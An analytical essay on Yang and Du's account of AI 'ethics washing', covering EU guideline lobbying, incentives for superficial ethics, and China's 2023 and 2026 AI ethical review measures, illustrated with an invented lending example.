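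According to Yang and Du, ethics washing combines a hypocritical motive with a false result. The false result is much easier to prove. A regulator can test whether a lender's program still marks people down for their address, but would probably need internal emails to show that the lender never meant its ethics committee to work. A sincere lender with a useless committee also does applicants the same harm. A regulator should therefore act on the false result alone and consider the motive, if at all, when setting the penalty.

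### Red lines and ethics committees

Yang and Du's most prominent example is the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The first draft contained red lines against lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people cannot understand or control, but the final version had none. Yang and Du cite a report that DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, pressed for their removal. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped draft the guidelines, called the result ethics washing.

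Dropping a red line doesn't obviously fit Yang and Du's own definition of ethics washing, because it is a concession, and people can make concessions openly. It becomes washing if they then present the weaker text as having dealt with the problem. Yang and Du are a little more careful than Metzinger here, writing that the expert group's work became a performance "to some extent". Later events strengthen the case for law, since legislators restored part of what the ethics guidelines had lost when the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned some forms of social scoring.

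Yang and Du also object to the membership of the expert group. They count four ethicists and 48 other experts, mainly from research institutes and industry, and conclude that the ethicists had almost no say. The group did have 52 members, and Metzinger gave the same split in 2019. The imbalance was real, but the count somewhat exaggerates it. Four is about right for professional philosophers, though it leaves out people such as Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, and the legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose proposal against ethics washing Yang and Du discuss in the same paper.

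Their remedy is to give AI ethicists a larger part in governance. They think scientists and business people should not dominate ethical assessment, however important both groups are to the technology. This is reasonable, but they also describe ethicists as partly driven by fame and money and exposed to the influence of technology companies, so an ethicist employed by the lender may be no more independent than its engineers.

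The same worry applies to the ethics committees that many technology companies have set up. Yang and Du note that there are few reports of how these committees work or what they achieve, and that people fear some are now just for show. Without such reports, outsiders probably can't tell whether the committees are useful, though the lack of reports is only weak evidence that they aren't.

### Why washing pays

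Yang and Du explain ethics washing by the motives of four groups. Companies that make AI products want profit. The institutions, scholars and company experts who produce ethical principles have their own interests. Consumers want their safety and rights protected, and public authorities want social order.

Another cause of ethics washing is doubt about whether AI ethics works at all. A cheap appearance of ethics is more attractive to a manager who suspects that an expensive safeguard will achieve little. Yang and Du mention Microsoft, which laid off its ethics and society team in 2023. Former members said the company's leaders had lost patience with long-term ethical questions under competitive pressure.

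Companies can also choose among many sets of principles. Yang and Du use Floridi's idea of "digital ethics shopping", in which a company selects or edits principles to justify what it already does. The lender could define fairness as applying the same cut-off score to everyone, which its program already does, and ignore that the score itself penalises poor districts. A greenwashing firm has less freedom to choose its principles because people broadly agree that the environment deserves protection.

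Yang and Du also argue that consumers and regulators contribute to ethics washing. Because these groups fear AI and doubt ethical principles, they demand stronger assurances, and companies respond by trying to look ethical. This is a plausible description of the market, but consumers and regulators who ask for assurances are not asking companies to mislead them.

The false assurance can work because the company knows far more about its product than consumers or regulators do (the information gap), and because checking its claims would cost them a lot (the cost gap). Roughly, ethics washing pays when a real solution costs more than creating the appearance of one plus whatever the company expects to lose if someone exposes it.

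Most of Yang and Du's remedies make exposure of ethics washing more likely. They propose educating consumers in technology ethics and giving them easier access to information. Companies would disclose, within the limits of trade secrecy, how they design for ethics and test whether those designs work. Public bodies would help consumers monitor products and gather evidence, and would keep channels open for them to defend their rights.

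They want companies to open the whole process of design, development and testing to inspection by regulators, and they expect ethical review to narrow the information gap considerably as it matures. They are less hopeful about the cost gap, because profit and the public interest conflict. To address it, they recommend detailed legal provisions on testing, assessment and traceability, and supervision that includes third-party representatives to offset ties between the parties. They also want to stop officials from using their powers for private gain.

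In the lender's case, the measures for regulators would probably do more good. A borrower who has been refused once can't see a pattern across 50,000 applications, however well educated she is, but a regulator with the test records can. The exception for trade secrets is a weakness, since the lender will certainly call its scoring formula a secret, though it could show the formula to the regulator in confidence. Yang and Du propose much less on penalties, and better detection may not change the lender's behaviour if it loses little when it is caught.

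### Flexible norms and fixed rules

The editors of the special issue value ethical governance for being more flexible than law. A few pages later, Yang and Du use the same Chinese word for flexibility, *linghuoxing*, to describe ethics washing, which they consider more flexible and better hidden than greenwashing. Both claims are true. Flexible norms allow a regulator to add a test for a new danger, but this flexibility is an advantage only if the company being judged can't use it to choose a test it will pass.

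Du's 2021 article with Wu Hong, on moving from principles to action, observed that the many sets of AI principles are converging. Yang and Du cite this observation but reply that the principles and schemes still don't fit together as one system. Du seems to have become less confident that agreement on principles will solve the problem. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also found that governments often fail to act on ethical principles, and proposed developing principles by methods that make them easier to implement. Wang Shuo (2026) made a similar complaint in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, reporting that organisations around the world published more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022, with few concrete measures to follow them.

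Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, made a more serious charge in a 2018 essay that describes ethics as an "escape from regulation". If companies offer ethics to avoid law, praising ethical governance for its speed may help them delay legislation that would bind them. In Yang and Du's summary, Wagner wants those responsible to identify the people affected early and keep the list up to date, accept independent external oversight, decide transparently and adopt stable standards. He also wants them to explain how their ethical norms relate to existing law, and not to let those norms replace fundamental rights.

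Yeung and her co-authors Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna go further and base the whole system on international human rights. They would apply human-rights norms to four activities: design and deliberation, assessment and testing, independent oversight with investigation and sanctions, and keeping traceable evidence. This directly addresses ethics shopping, because a company can't pick the rights it prefers. The approach rules out some of the lender's excuses, but a right against discrimination doesn't determine which statistical measure of fairness the lender should use, and governments disagree about what many rights require.

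Yang and Du draw on both approaches but don't adopt human rights or any other standard as their own. This is probably the largest gap in their plan, because a regulator could have every record of the lender's tests and still not know what result the lender should have achieved.

### China's rules on ethical review

China has been building a system of ethical review that resembles some of these proposals. There is no evidence that Du's work shaped it, and Yang and Du refer to the official policies as already under way. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on governing the ethics of science and technology on 20 March 2022, as the editors of *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* recorded that year. Ten bodies led by the science ministry followed with the *Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology (Trial)* (2023). The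 measures cover research on people and animals, and other projects that may threaten health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

Local governments have added their own rules. Chongqing's science and technology bureau (2024) extended its ethical review guide to the four kinds of AI activity covered by the national ethical norms of 2021, and lists those norms among the guide's legal and regulatory bases. Norms that began as ethical guidance have thus become part of an official procedure, which is perhaps the best argument for Du's mix of flexible and fixed measures.

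In August 2025 the industry ministry and other bodies published draft measures specifically for AI. Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Du's university, welcomed them in the *Xinmin Evening News* that October. He contrasted them with the EU's AI Act, which puts law above ethics and contains no system of ethical review, whereas China wants ethics and law to support each other. The ministry and nine other government departments have since issued the *Measures for the Ethical Review and Services of AI Science and Technology (Trial)* (2026), which are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the announcement on 3 April.

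Two articles that Zhu discussed changed between the draft and the final version. In CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), the draft of article 9 required an ethics committee only in organisations with "the necessary prerequisites". The final version removes this phrase and refers to the 2023 measures' requirements. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* takes this to mean that every organisation developing AI must have a committee. This reading is too strong, because article 12 lets an organisation without one use an outside service centre.

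Article 15 contains the questions a reviewer should ask. The final version adds separate headings for privacy and human well-being, alongside fairness, control, transparency and traceability. It still calls for logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems. The draft said these logs were for finding the exact stage at which something went wrong and determining who was responsible. The final article leaves this out, and article 3 no longer includes "strengthening accountability" in its general principles. Du wants rules that prevent organised irresponsibility, so for him these omissions are a step backwards, even if investigators can still use the logs in the same way.

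The lender would have to give its committee a risk assessment and explain how its algorithm works, where its data comes from and how it is tested. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, which gives ethicists the kind of role Yang and Du want for them. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop them, which gives it far more power than the committee in the invented example.

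But the lender still appoints and pays for the committee. The rules call for effective measures to protect its independence but don't specify any. If the committee decides the risks are no greater than those of everyday life, two members can handle the review. The 2026 measures also don't require the committee's decisions to be published, so borrowers might never learn whether it examined the program properly. Organisations have to register their committees and file annual reports with the authorities, which helps the regulator more than the public.

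For riskier projects, government-appointed experts check the committee's conclusion. 中国电子报, a Chinese electronics-industry newspaper, lists three types:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health

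A driverless car would probably be on this list, and a companion robot might be. The loan program would not, although it could do serious harm. Under article 26, developers can also skip the expert check if their product already goes through registration, filing or approval that takes ethics into account, as many generative AI services do. This exemption avoids duplicate work, but its value depends on how seriously the other regulator treats ethics.

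The final rules no longer let a service centre review a project and then carry out the expert check on its own decision, an improvement on the draft that matters for ethics washing. For penalties, the rules refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A lender that runs a superficial review may therefore face little punishment unless it has also broken one of those laws.

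The system is still new. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot that would start in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). By August the ministry was organising review and services in several cities, and China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, the *Beijing News* reported. These standards cover AI in general, so their number is weak evidence of progress on ethics. Good technical standards would help considerably, because under article 15 committees must judge whether an algorithm's design is "reasonable", and two committees could easily reach different conclusions about the same loan program.

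### A say for the public, or its acceptance

Yang and Du want everyone affected by an AI product to take part in assessing and developing it, through methods such as constructive technology assessment. This approach, which began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, brings users, critics and others into the assessment of a technology while its developers can still change it. Before using the program, the lender would invite people from the poor districts to discuss it. They might point out that many families there share an address, so one person's unpaid debt counts against everyone at that address. Yang and Du say they want to make the technology fit such people's values and needs.

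They give this proposal only one sentence, in a passage about guiding the public's attitude towards AI ethics. They want to use education and public communication to make people more rational, and more realistic about what ethics can achieve. They also want to end unrealistic or misleading accounts in advertising and cultural works.

Some of this would protect the public. A borrower who knows that "ethically reviewed" may mean very little is harder to fool, and people need some knowledge to take part in an assessment. A ban on misleading advertisements also restrains companies. Extending the ban to cultural works is much harder to defend. A novelist who invents a corrupt ethics committee isn't misleading anyone about a product, and may give readers a useful warning.

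Treating public distrust as something to correct is also a problem. Yang and Du doubt that AI ethics is effective and describe companies that deceive people about it, so by their own evidence the public's suspicion is fairly realistic. Their plan for after a company is exposed includes psychological help for victims and rebuilding the public's moral confidence, but that confidence should return only when the company has actually changed.

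On balance, the proposal seeks the public's acceptance more than it gives the public a say. Yang and Du don't specify who would choose the participants, whether companies would have to answer the participants' objections, or what would happen if the participants rejected a product. The residents could explain the problem with shared addresses, and the lender could still continue as before. A survey like the one in the special issue wouldn't give the public a say either, because respondents rate values without deciding anything.

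Other Chinese work goes further on public participation. Research on "participatory ethical norms" treats the involvement of different groups as part of making the norms, with responsibility shared among them, and proposes testing rules in limited regulatory experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021) call for relatively ample room for public expression and want all affected groups to be able to join public discussion of AI safety. This matters because people can't take much part in governing AI if they can't criticise it freely, though a right to discuss AI doesn't give them a share in decisions about it.

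Official policy is closer to the educational side of Yang and Du's plan. In its 2021 norms, the national committee asks people to learn about AI ethics and join discussions, without underrating or exaggerating the risks. Article 7 of the 2026 measures, which covers publicity and education, encourages public participation. Article 10 lists the experts a committee needs, but not users or other affected people. An applicant whose project is refused can appeal within three working days, but the measures provide no similar appeal for people who object to an approval. They can report violations through channels that article 31 directs authorities and organisations to keep open, as Yang and Du recommend, but a biased loan program that has passed its review may not count as a violation.

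The state also has an interest in the review. CSET describes protecting the Communist Party-led social order as one of the review's purposes, and the ability to mobilise public opinion is one of the grounds for an expert check. A government could use that ground against a program that spreads lies or one that helps people organise a complaint.

More participation wouldn't always lead to more caution. Wang Shuo describes research on Chinese social media after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Official and elite commentators strongly condemned He, but some members of the public thought it more important for China to lead in the technology than to follow international ethics. Participants in constructive technology assessment could similarly support a product that ethicists want to stop. Yang and Du would then have to decide whether the public needed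 more education or had reached a different view.
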